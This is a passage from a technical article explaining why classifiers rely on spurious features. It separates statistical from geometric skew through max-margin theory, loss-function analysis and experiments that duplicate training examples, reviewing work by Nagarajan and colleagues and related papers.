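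On the four points with $B = 2$, the same equations give a classifier that mislabels the minority until about $t = 3$ at $p = 0.9$ and about $t = 43$ at $p = 0.99$. A much larger $B$ barely changes these times, because $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ still levels off at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the invariant weight only has to exceed it. Once it does, the classifier labels all four points correctly and again errs only if the features themselves change.

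### The theorem for other easy-to-learn tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues extended the analysis to any easy-to-learn task, with invariant features of any dimension. They assumed that these features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set, which rules out a geometric skew. An ordinary random sample does not meet this condition exactly, because the larger group usually contains more extreme points.

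Let $M$ be the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training point, and let $c = 2(2M-1)/B^2$. For a classifier without a constant term, started at zero and trained in very small steps on the exponential loss, they proved that

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{M\ln(t+1)}\right) \;\le\; \frac{B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}(t)}{|\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{inv}}(t)\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{inv}}|} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln(t+1)}\right)$$

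for every training point once $t$ is large enough. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors. The middle expression compares the spurious feature's contribution to the output with that of the invariant features. The informal version in the paper's main text replaces $c$ with 1 and omits $M$.

The proof has four steps:

1. Because the two groups have the same invariant features, the rate of change of the spurious weight is a product of two factors. One is the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin from the invariant features alone. The other is $B\,(p\,e^{-B w_{\mathrm{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{B w_{\mathrm{sp}}})$.
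2. The second factor is zero when $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is positive below that level and negative above it, so a spurious weight that starts at zero can never cross the level.
3. By the convergence theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the margin from the invariant features lies between $0.5\ln(1+t)$ and $2M\ln(1+t)$ for large $t$. Dividing the level in step 2 by the smaller of these gives the upper bound.
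4. The first factor in step 1 is at least $(1+t)^{-2M}$. Integrating over time shows that $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ reaches at least $\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$. Dividing by the larger margin in step 3 gives the lower bound.

Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$, so without a statistical skew the classifier never relies on the spurious feature. They are loose at other values. For the four points at $p = 0.9$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the constants in the proof give bounds of 0.017 and 0.32, and the true ratio is 0.17. As $p$ approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit, but the lower bound levels off.

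The same argument gives a more precise result for late training. The pulls of the support vectors fall only like $1/t$, which adds up to an unlimited total push, so $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ converges to the level in step 2. The support vectors' own margins grow like $\ln t$. For these points, the ratio therefore approaches

$$\frac{B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}}{|\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{inv}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{inv}}|} \approx \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\ln t}.$$

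On the four points, this gives 0.16 at $t = 1{,}000$.

### How the loss function changes the result

Most practitioners use the logistic loss, for which the four-point equations with $B = 1$ have only an implicit solution:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_{\mathrm{maj}} + e^{m_{\mathrm{maj}}} &= 2pt + 1,\\
m_{\mathrm{min}} + e^{m_{\mathrm{min}}} &= 2(1-p)t + 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

At $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.76 at $t = 1$, 0.56 at $t = 10$ and 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$. The ratio starts to fall a little later than under the exponential loss and then follows nearly the same path. The spurious weight rises to about 1.14 and then settles back to 1.10, so the claim that it never shrinks is exactly true only for the exponential loss.

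The logistic theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues gives an upper bound on the ratio, for large $t$, of $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ divided by $\ln(0.5t+1)$. This is negative whenever $p$ is above 0.5, because the fraction $\frac{1-p}{p}$ is upside down. Even with $\frac{p}{1-p}$ in its place, the bound fails for $p$ above about 0.93, because the invariant weight then grows more slowly than assumed in the proof. For both losses, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}/(2\ln t)$ is a safe approximation at late times.

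The ratio falls much faster under the squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the output and the label. On the four points with $B = 1$, the margins are $1 - e^{-2pt}$ and $1 - e^{-2(1-p)t}$. For $p = 0.9$, the ratio again starts at 0.8, but falls to 0.07 by $t = 10$ and to about $10^{-9}$ by $t = 100$. The extremely slow recovery is therefore a property of losses with exponential tails, whose gradients fade as the margins grow.

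Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved a more realistic model with squared loss. They trained a linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent on two equally common clusters of high-dimensional Gaussian data. The direction between the clusters (the spurious direction) predicted the label for 90% of the points, and another direction (the invariant one) predicted it for all of them. The classifier first aligned with the spurious direction and later turned to the invariant one. In their example, the first process was about 160 times as fast as the second because of the size of the spurious feature relative to the noise.

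The squared loss does not always remove the skew, however. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that linear networks trained on clustered data learn the features of larger clusters faster, and that these features can also keep more influence after training has converged. In their formula, a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of $\pi/(\pi + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters and the cluster centres are assumed to be perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin. Every cluster gets a weight of 1 if the variance is zero, but with a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets 0.9 and one with 10% gets 0.5.

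Frequency can thus affect where training ends as well as the path it takes. This also applies to logistic regression when the classes overlap, because its finite optimum depends on how many points of each kind there are. In such cases, longer training will not remove the effect of a statistical skew.

### When the groups differ near the boundary

If the two groups do not have the same invariant features, $p$ no longer determines the spurious weight by itself. Let $A_{\mathrm{maj}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{min}}$ be the sums of $e^{-m}$ over each group, where $m$ is again the margin from the invariant features alone. Gradient descent on the exponential loss then moves $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ towards

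$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{A_{\mathrm{maj}}}{A_{\mathrm{min}}}.$$

At the start of training, every term in these sums is 1, so the level depends on the group sizes. Later, the points closest to the boundary dominate both sums.

In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) derived the same equation for the constant term $b$ of a linear classifier. The constant acts like a spurious feature of size 1 whose sign matches the label of every positive point, so the larger class corresponds to the majority group. They chose data whose max-margin boundary passes through the origin, so any shift of the boundary is temporary.

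In their two-dimensional experiments, $b$ first followed the imbalance in class sizes and then, after about 100 passes through the data, the imbalance in the number of support vectors in each class. When the two imbalances pointed in opposite directions, $b$ changed sign. For the most uneven set of support vectors, the theory predicted a final value of 0.144, and they measured about 0.14 after ten million passes.

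Despite the shift, accuracy on ordinary test data reached 100% within about 100 passes. On test points very close to the true boundary, accuracy fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million passes. Vedantam and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the recovery time grows exponentially with the final value of $b$. Measuring the statistical skew by counting points across the whole dataset can therefore be misleading, because the imbalance near the boundary can be different and matters more late in training.

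The two skews can also appear together. Suppose $B = 1$, every majority point is at invariant distance $\kappa$ from the boundary, and every minority point is at distance 1. Late in training on the exponential loss, the weights satisfy

$$w_{\mathrm{sp}} \approx \frac{1-\kappa}{2}\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - a(\kappa),$$

where $a(\kappa)$ depends only on $\kappa$ and is zero at $\kappa = 1$. The geometric skew adds a part that grows in step with the invariant weight, while the statistical skew adds a fixed amount. At $\kappa = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, the spurious weight is about $0.4\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.89$.

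For a linear classifier whose spurious feature has its own coordinate, the two skews can be distinguished by plotting the spurious weight against the invariant weight, $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$, during training. If the curve flattens out, the reliance on the spurious feature is statistical and will fade as the weights grow. If the curve keeps rising in a straight line, there is a geometric skew, and the slope is the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight that will remain in the limit. With several invariant features, the smallest margin they give any majority point can replace $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$, although the slope then has a different scale.

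### What stopping early costs

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer it takes to learn small groups. They trained networks on CIFAR10 after discarding 99% of the images in one class. Depending on the network, accuracy on that class took between 145% and 450% longer to reach 90% than overall training accuracy did. On census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the training set, the figure was 416%. They concluded that stopping training early tends to produce classifiers that reflect only the majority.

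These experiments concern rare groups in general, with no designated spurious feature, so they show the delay but not what the classifier relied on during it. The accompanying theory also assumes that the loss has well-defined minima, which the logistic loss lacks on separable data.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) derives the delay exactly in a small model of class imbalance. If the majority classes are $R$ times as large as the minority classes, the time to learn the majority's features is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, while the time to learn the minority's features does not depend on $R$. The delay also depends on the optimiser. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) proved that, for several rescaled methods, the time needed to leave the majority-dominated phase depends less on the size of the minority than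 it does for plain gradient descent.

Longer training can also increase the loss on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the excess logistic loss on such data vanishes for a classifier stopped at a suitable time but grows without bound if training continues forever. Reaching a low error rate also takes only polynomially many samples with early stopping, compared with exponentially many for any classifier that fits the training data perfectly.

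In that setting, unlike in an easy-to-learn task, the labels are noisy and the test distribution does not change. But many real datasets have both noisy labels and a spurious correlation. On such a dataset, an engineer who uses the loss on held-out data from the training distribution to decide when to stop training may get a classifier that gives well-calibrated probabilities but still relies heavily on the background.

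## Separating the two causes by duplicating training examples

In a linear classifier, plotting the spurious weight against the invariant weight shows which skew is responsible. A neural network has no single weight for the background, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead duplicated some of the training examples. This changes how much each group counts in the loss without changing the geometry of the data.

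### What copying an example changes

The max-margin problem depends only on which points occur, so copying a point does not change the max-margin classifier or any of the norms. It does change the loss, because a point that occurs nine times is counted nine times in the average. Copying therefore changes $p$ without changing $\kappa$.

In the set of a hundred cow and camel photographs with the two animals at odd angles, $p$ is 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. If we include each of the ten minority photographs nine times, the groups have equal weight and $p$ drops to 0.5, but $\kappa$ stays at 0.5 because the odd angles are still only in the majority. If we instead keep only ten ordinary majority photographs and include each nine times, the set still has 90 majority and 10 minority photographs, so $p$ stays at 0.9, but $\kappa$ rises to 1.

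### Four training sets

The number of distinct examples in each group can be balanced or not, and so can the total weight of each group. This gives four training sets. For a dataset with 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples, they could look like this:

| Training set | Majority group | Minority group | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | 1,000 distinct | 1,000 distinct | 2,000 |
| Statistical skew only | 1,000 distinct, nine times each | 1,000 distinct | 10,000 |
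| Geometric skew only | 9,000 distinct | 1,000 distinct, nine times each | 18,000 |
| Both skews | 9,000 distinct | 1,000 distinct | 10,000 |

All four datasets contain the same minority examples, and the last is the original dataset. The second and fourth have the same size and the same ratio of majority to minority examples, and differ only in that the fourth has 8,000 more distinct majority examples. These extra examples should help a classifier learn the invariant feature, so if minority accuracy is lower with them, that is good evidence of a geometric skew.

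The balancing has to happen separately within each label. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the group counts for CelebA, the celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 training photographs of blond people show men. The data still look almost balanced overall, with $p$ at 0.55, because blond women and non-blond men together make up 89,754 of the 162,770 training photographs.

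The earlier example with two distances shows what to expect from a linear classifier on the four sets. Let $B = 1$, and let every point lie at invariant distance 1, except that the larger majority group lies at distance 0.2. Under the exponential loss, the ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ then changes during training as follows:

| Training set | After the first step | When $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = 10$ | In the limit |
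|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical skew only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Geometric skew only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Both skews | 2.86 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

A statistical skew alone makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature most at the start of training, and the reliance then fades. If the skew is only geometric, the reliance is absent just after the first step and grows as training continues. A comparison at a single moment can therefore miss either cause, so recording minority accuracy throughout training is useful. If that accuracy falls over time even though the groups have equal weight, the cause is probably geometric.

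### Handwritten digits with a statistical skew only

Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on two of the four sets, the one with no skew and the one with only a statistical skew. Their first task used the same two classes of digits as before, this time with a fully connected network that had three layers of width 400. The spurious feature was a second channel in each image, in which every pixel was either 0 or a constant $B$.

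They put each of 30,000 images into both groups, once with the channel that agreed with its label and once with the other channel, making a control set of 60,000 points. Because the two groups contain the same images, a linear classifier would have $\kappa = 1$ exactly. Equal numbers of different images would not guarantee this.

For the skewed set they added 270,000 copies drawn at random from the majority group, for a total of 330,000 points and a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1. (They write at one point in the appendix that they duplicated the minority, but both the main text and the definition of the set give the majority.) Each majority image gets nine extra copies on average, usually between 4 and 15. The originals stay in the set, so the geometry is unchanged, although some majority images get more weight than others.

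Nagarajan and colleagues trained with $B = 0.1$ and with $B = 1$, then changed the size of the spurious feature at test time and tested on the minority and majority groups separately. The network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy under these shifts than the control network. They present the results as curves, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

The spurious feature is not small even at $B = 0.1$, because the channel has 784 pixels. The channel's two versions are 2.8 apart at $B = 0.1$ and 28 apart at $B = 1$. Changing the scale at test time is useful because a classifier can rely on the channel without making errors at the training scale, as it did on the four points.

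### Coloured lines on photographs

The second task used all ten classes of CIFAR10 and a 20-layer ResNet. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first channel. Each of the four lines had a pixel value of either $0.5 + 0.5B$ or $0.5 - 0.5B$, and they assigned a different one of the 16 possible combinations to each class.

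The control set contains 5,000 images, each repeated ten times, once with each combination of lines. The lines match the class in 10% of the resulting 50,000 points, which is the rate for ten classes when the lines and the class are uncorrelated. With two classes, that rate would be 50%.

They then added 405,000 copies of the points whose lines matched the class, for a total of 455,000 points. The paper gives the resulting ratio of matching points to others as 10:1, but the calculation in its footnote is wrong. Adding the copies to the original 5,000 matching points gives 410,000, compared with 45,000 others, or about 9:1. A 10:1 ratio would require 445,000 copies, though the error hardly matters for the result.

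The network trained on the skewed set was again less robust to changes in the lines. One sentence in the appendix reverses this result, contradicting the main text and the appendix's own explanation. Accuracy was low for both networks because there were only 5,000 distinct images.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a ResNet on a version of this task without duplicated images. The lines matched the class in half of the images and showed one of the other nine combinations at random in the rest, with $B = 0.5$. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points or more on test images without this correlation. They attributed the drop to a geometric skew, arguing that a ResNet needs larger weights to fit more images.

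We cannot establish that from this run, because an ordinary training set has both skews. We also cannot subtract the effect measured with duplicated examples, because the correlation is much stronger in the duplicated set. There, a combination of lines occurs 82 times as often with its own class as with any other single class, compared with 9 times as often in the ordinary set.

### Experiments with a geometric skew only

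Nagarajan and colleagues did not train a network with only a geometric skew, but other researchers have come close to doing so. Many studies of spurious correlations give each group the same total weight in the loss, which on average has the same effect as copying examples from the smaller groups. Nagarajan and colleagues note in their talk slides that this weighting addresses the statistical skew but not the geometric one.

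In their 2020 study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups equally and trained networks of different widths on CelebA. The narrowest network did not fit the training data perfectly and had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%. When Sagawa and colleagues instead discarded images until all four groups were the same size, which removes both skews, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the training images had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

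A gap this large could also arise without the spurious feature, because the network has seen few distinct examples of the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, again with equally weighted groups. Larger models had an error of about 55% on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, larger models no longer did worse. However, the invariant features in this dataset are very noisy, so this is not an easy-to-learn task.

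Idrissi and colleagues compared three of the four sets on four benchmarks. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related and the spurious feature is a negation word, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Both skews | Geometric skew only | No skew |
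|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |

Removing the statistical skew seems to add 4.9 points on average, and removing the geometric skew seems to add another 0.4, which is well within the variation between runs. For several reasons, this small second gain does not show that the geometric skew is unimportant.

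Idrissi and colleagues removed the geometric skew by discarding data, so the 0.4 points are net of the harm from training on far fewer images. On CelebA, they kept only 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs. Equalising the group sizes also equalised the class sizes in three of the four datasets, so some of the 4.9 points may be due to class balance rather than the spurious feature.

They also tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. If a geometric skew lowers that accuracy late in training, this procedure will hide much of the effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained their large networks until the networks fitted the data perfectly, and found a gap of more than 45 points on CelebA.

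A linear example from Idrissi and colleagues supports this explanation. It has one almost noiseless invariant feature, a spurious feature with $p = 0.9$ and four times the scale, and 1,200 noise features. When the groups were weighted equally, the classifier did well on its worst group if training stopped at the right time, but got worse with further training, as the linear theory predicts for a geometric skew. When the groups were equal in size, the classifier learned to rely on the invariant feature.

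LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found something similar in large pretrained networks. They weighted the classes equally, not the groups, so their experiment only approximates a purely geometric skew. On CelebA, this raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%. They did not stop training early, and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual.

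When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by duplicating examples, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training, until it was no better than without any balancing. It did not collapse when they balanced the classes by discarding data instead. They believe the networks overfitted the blond men, whose photographs were repeated many times in training. That fits the noise-fitting account of the geometric skew, but they did not test whether the networks were using gender to classify everyone else.

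### The survey data

The survey on eating habits and obesity is an example of how to run the test on tabular data. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted a max-margin classifier, so the imbalance of 581 people to 10 cannot directly have caused the drop in accuracy from 99.5% to 57.2%. For a linear model on separable data, fitting a max-margin classifier therefore measures the geometric skew alone, without duplicating any examples.

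To isolate the statistical skew, they made two training sets of 500 points each. In both sets, the two groups had the same number of distinct people, but duplicated examples raised the majority group's share to 75% of the points in one set and 85% in the other. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss, a step size of 0.01 and batches of 32 points for 10,000 epochs (about 160,000 steps). This was far longer than the classifier needed to label every training point correctly.

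The transport feature's share of the weight norm fell slowly towards a final value close to zero, and it fell more slowly in the set with the 85% majority. This agrees with the theory for data without a geometric skew, in which the spurious weight levels off at 0.55 for the first set and 0.87 for the second.

The two groups contained equal numbers of people, but not the same people, so a small geometric skew could remain. If no one in the minority was copied, the minority had 125 people in one set and 75 in the other, so the two sets differ in more than $p$. A cleaner design would put every person in both groups by copying each row and reversing its transport feature, as with the digits. Some of the new rows would describe unlikely people, but this matters little if the only purpose is to diagnose the classifier. The code published by Nagarajan and colleagues covers these survey experiments,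 so they are the easiest place to start.

### Failures without either skew

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the two skews probably account for every failure of linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks. Their control experiment suggests that this is not true of neural networks. The control set of photographs with coloured lines had neither skew, but the accuracy of a ResNet trained on it still changed somewhat when they changed the lines. They suspected causes specific to how networks learn representations.

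An unnoticed correlation probably doesn't explain the remaining effect, because the control set contains every image with every combination of lines. A simpler possible explanation is that the network never saw the lines at other scales during training. If a linear classifier gives the same output for two values of a feature, its weight on that feature is zero, so it ignores the feature at every value, but a non-linear network can give the same output for both training values and a different output for a third. Testing the control network on every combination of lines at the training scale would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the new scales.

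In a 2022 workshop paper, Lynch and colleagues tested the broader claim that spurious correlations explain why classifiers do worse on new distributions and that careful augmentation and balancing can fix this. After they removed the correlations they could identify, a performance gap remained. This is evidence that the two skews do not fully explain the gap in networks, but it does not contradict the theorems, which cover linear classifiers and assume that the invariant features keep the same distribution.

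The gap could also come from correlations that are hard for people to interpret, such as fine textures. Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in the data, so a training set balanced for one labelled feature may still be skewed for another. The duplication test can show how much a network relies on a feature the engineer has named, and which skew is responsible, but it cannot rule out that the network also relies on other spurious features.

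### How the test can mislead

Data augmentation can undo the separation. Many training programs randomly crop, flip or recolour each image every time they load it, so copies of the same image are no longer identical. If a majority image occurs ten times per epoch and its minority version once, 50 epochs of training will use up to 500 variants of the majority image and 50 of the minority one. The majority again has more distinct examples, which restores the geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues trained their ResNets without augmentation. An engineer who needs augmentation could create a fixed set of augmented images first and copy those.

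Using few distinct images adds another cause of failure. With 5,000 photographs, a ResNet learns the shapes of animals and vehicles poorly, so the invariant feature it learns only partly predicts the label on new images. The network may then do better on average by using the lines, as in the tasks with a noisy invariant feature. Repetition also encourages memorisation. If Nagarajan and colleagues used their standard 200 epochs, the network trained on each matching image about 16,400 times on average. It is worth checking that the control network is accurate on ordinary test images before interpreting any difference between the sets.

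The dataset has to be split before any examples are duplicated. Otherwise, copies of the same image can end up in both the training and validation sets, and validation accuracy will then partly measure memorisation.

The sets also differ in size, so training for the same number of epochs takes a different number of steps on each. An epoch on the skewed digits takes 5.5 times as many steps as one on the control set, and for the photographs it takes 9.1 times as many. Nagarajan and colleagues give standard training lengths of 50 epochs for the digits and 200 for the photographs, and mention no adjustment for the larger sets.

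The exact solution for the four points shows what difference this makes. Let $T$ be the training time on the control set, again measured as the step size times the number of steps. At a ratio of 10:1 and $B = 1$, the exponential loss gives these results for $T = 100$:

| Training | Minority margin | Majority margin | Ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control set | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
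| Skewed set, same number of epochs | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.20 |
| Skewed set, same number of steps | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.28 |

When trained for equal epochs, the classifier trains on each minority point as often as it does with the control set, and the minority margin is the same. If the number of steps is equal instead, it trains on each minority point less often, so the margin is smaller and the reliance on the spurious feature looks worse. In the linear theory, the extra steps on the skewed set reduce this reliance, so they cannot explain why the skewed networks of Nagarajan and colleagues were less robust. In a real network, more steps could also increase overfitting. Training the control network for 5.5 times as many epochs would test for this in the digit experiment.

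## Judging how far the linear account applies to deep networks

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers stayed fixed during training, the theory of the two skews would apply to the last layer. But ordinary training also changes the earlier layers, using the same skewed data, so the learned features may mix the background with the animal's shape or leave the shape out. The linear account can explain how the last layer weights its features, but not why the network learned them.

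### Distance from initialisation as a stand-in for the norm

Part of the max-margin theory extends to networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that gradient descent on losses with exponential tails also drives fully connected networks towards solutions of a max-margin problem, in which the norm covers the weights of all layers. These solutions meet only the first-order conditions for an optimum. Just one linear classifier meets those conditions, and it has the smallest norm, but many solutions can meet them in a network, so a trained network may not have the smallest norm. The proof of the lower bound on the spurious weight compares the trained classifier's norm with that of another classifier and relies on the trained one having the smallest, so it does not apply to networks.

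There is also no obvious network version of $\kappa$, because the margin has no standard definition for networks. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted all its training data. For a fully connected network on the digits, this distance grew with the number of images, as the max-margin norm does. For a ResNet on CIFAR10 trained with Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off, which they attributed to the decay. When they switched to stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the distance again grew with the number of images.

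Distance is only a proxy for the norm, because the norm in $\kappa$ is the one needed for a fixed margin of 1, while a network fits its data as soon as every margin is positive. On the four-point task, a linear classifier fits the data after one step. At $p = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, its weights have by then moved 1.28 times the step size under the exponential loss, so the distance depends on the step size.

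Training time also affects the distance. Some of the ResNets never got past 99% training accuracy, and for these Nagarajan and colleagues reported the weights at the last epoch, the 200th. Larger training sets take more steps per epoch, so some of the measured growth may reflect longer training. The growth makes a geometric skew plausible in networks, such as the ResNet that failed on photographs with coloured lines, but it does not give a value of $\kappa$ to use in the bounds.

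### Cats and dogs in two colours

The geometric argument is more useful for finding spurious features that are not visible in the images. Nagarajan and colleagues coloured photographs of cats and dogs bluish or greenish, regardless of the animal. They took one colour channel of each photograph and, for a bluish image, put 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green. For a greenish image, they did the reverse.

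A ResNet was trained on 18,000 images, of which about 20 were greenish. When it was tested on greenish images only, its accuracy dropped by at least 20 percentage points, although colour was unrelated to the label. Checking whether colour predicted the label would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The explanation uses the sum and the difference of the two channels. The sum is the original image whatever the colour, so it can serve as the invariant feature. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9 times the original image if the photograph is bluish and −0.9 times if it is greenish. If some set of weights separates cats from dogs in the original images, applying those weights to the difference gives a number that agrees with the label on bluish images and tends to disagree on greenish ones. This number acts as a spurious feature, with the bluish images as the majority group and the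 20 greenish ones as the minority. Fitting 20 images requires only a small norm, which creates a geometric skew.

The argument is informal, and a linear calculation shows that it lacks a factor needed to produce errors. If a linear classifier trains on bluish images alone, the least-norm solution divides its weights between the channels in the ratio 95 to 5. The weighted sum of the pixels in a greenish image is then about 0.105 times that of its bluish version. The change in color shrinks the sum without changing its sign, so it causes no errors by itself.

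The errors come from the constant term $b$. Pixel values are never negative, so the boundary between the classes usually needs a large constant. Suppose the weighted sum is 4 for a typical bluish cat and 2 for a typical bluish dog, with $b = -3$. The sums for their greenish versions are 0.42 and 0.21, so the classifier labels both as dogs. This exact classifier doesn't fit the 20 greenish training images, but a small correction may be enough to fit them.

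A similar experiment on digits counts against the simpler explanation that the network had hardly seen any greenish images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on digits that were brighter in the first channel than in the second, and accuracy fell when they tested the networks on digits that appeared only in the second. A control network trained on digits with equal brightness in both channels was robust to the same test, even though it had never seen a digit in the second channel alone. In the control data the difference between the channels is always zero, so nothing in training leads the network to use it.

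The cats-and-dogs failure diminished when 10% of the training images were greenish. Failures of similar size occur with much larger minorities in standard tasks, where colour itself correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the spurious feature. The signal separating cats from dogs in the channel difference is much weaker than the signal separating blue from green. The side condition of their lower bound follows the same pattern, since a smaller $B$ requires a smaller minority norm relative to the majority norm.

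### A brighter line in one channel

In a second experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a vertical line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR10 image, whatever its class. They trained a ResNet with the line at one brightness and tested the network at other brightnesses. A brighter line lowered accuracy by at least 27 percentage points.

The line is unrelated to the label, so neither skew applies directly. The proposed explanation is that the data violate constraint 5, which requires the input to list the invariant and spurious features separately. The third channel contains both the line and a copy of the image, so a max-margin classifier puts some weight on that channel's pixels, and changing the line then changes the output.

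In a control experiment, the third channel contained only the line, without the image, and the network's accuracy no longer depended on the line's brightness. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the control network was also trained at only one brightness. Adding random Gaussian noise to the inputs did not cause a failure either, presumably because such noise rarely lines up with the learned weights. Networks trained with a horizontal line in half of the images were more robust than those trained with only vertical lines.

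The linear argument correctly explains which channel causes the failure, but not the full 27-point drop. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Nagarajan and colleagues added 4 to every pixel in the third channel and divided by 9, which left only a faint copy of the image. A linear max-margin classifier would give this channel about a ninth of the weight of the others. Moving the line from the brighter of the two training settings to the brightest test setting raises the line's pixel values by a third of the full range. With such small weights, this has the same effect as a change of only about 4% in an ordinary channel.

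### When the network must learn the invariant feature

In the experiments so far, the linear argument takes the features as given. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network that has to learn its invariant feature during training.

Each input in their task has $d$ coordinates, all either +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so it is positive exactly when they differ. The third coordinate is the spurious feature and equals the label with probability $p$. The other $d - 3$ coordinates are random noise.

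The task meets all five constraints on easy-to-learn tasks if the classifier is a network. A linear classifier could not use the invariant feature, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ by itself is correlated with the label.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss. Each step uses a batch of new examples, so the network cannot memorise a few minority points. The invariant coordinates also have the same distribution in both groups. These two conditions remove the usual sources of a geometric skew.

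LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, where $\eta$ is the step size and the lengths hold up to constant factors:

1. For about $\sqrt{\ln d}/(\eta\sqrt{d})$ steps, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious coordinate comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. For about $\ln\ln d/\eta$ steps, the spurious weights grow exponentially. By the end, the sign of the network's output matches the spurious coordinate on almost every input.
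3. For most of the remaining training, the spurious weights grow more slowly and the network makes almost no progress on XOR.

The spurious feature dominates early in training because of the first gradient. In the linear four-point task, the first step changes the invariant weight by 1 and the spurious weight by $(2p-1)B$. For XOR, the average of the label times $x_1$ or $x_2$ is zero, while for the spurious coordinate it is still $2p - 1$, so the invariant weights can only grow from small random imbalances in the starting weights. Both kinds of weight then grow by a similar factor per step, but the spurious weights have a head start of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

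In the third phase, the spurious feature also hinders learning of the invariant one in two ways. First, as in the linear model, majority examples have large margins, so their gradients are small. The second effect does not occur in the linear model. A ReLU unit outputs zero for some inputs and a weighted sum for the rest, and it can learn XOR only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect which inputs give zero. Once the spurious weight is large, the spurious coordinate almost always determines which inputs do. Within each of the two groups, the unit is linear in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it gets almost no gradient towards XOR.

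The theorem describes the network at about the point in training when the same kind of network would have learned XOR without a spurious feature. With probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group, for a large constant $C$. The theorem does not cover what happens if training continues.

### How rare the minority must be

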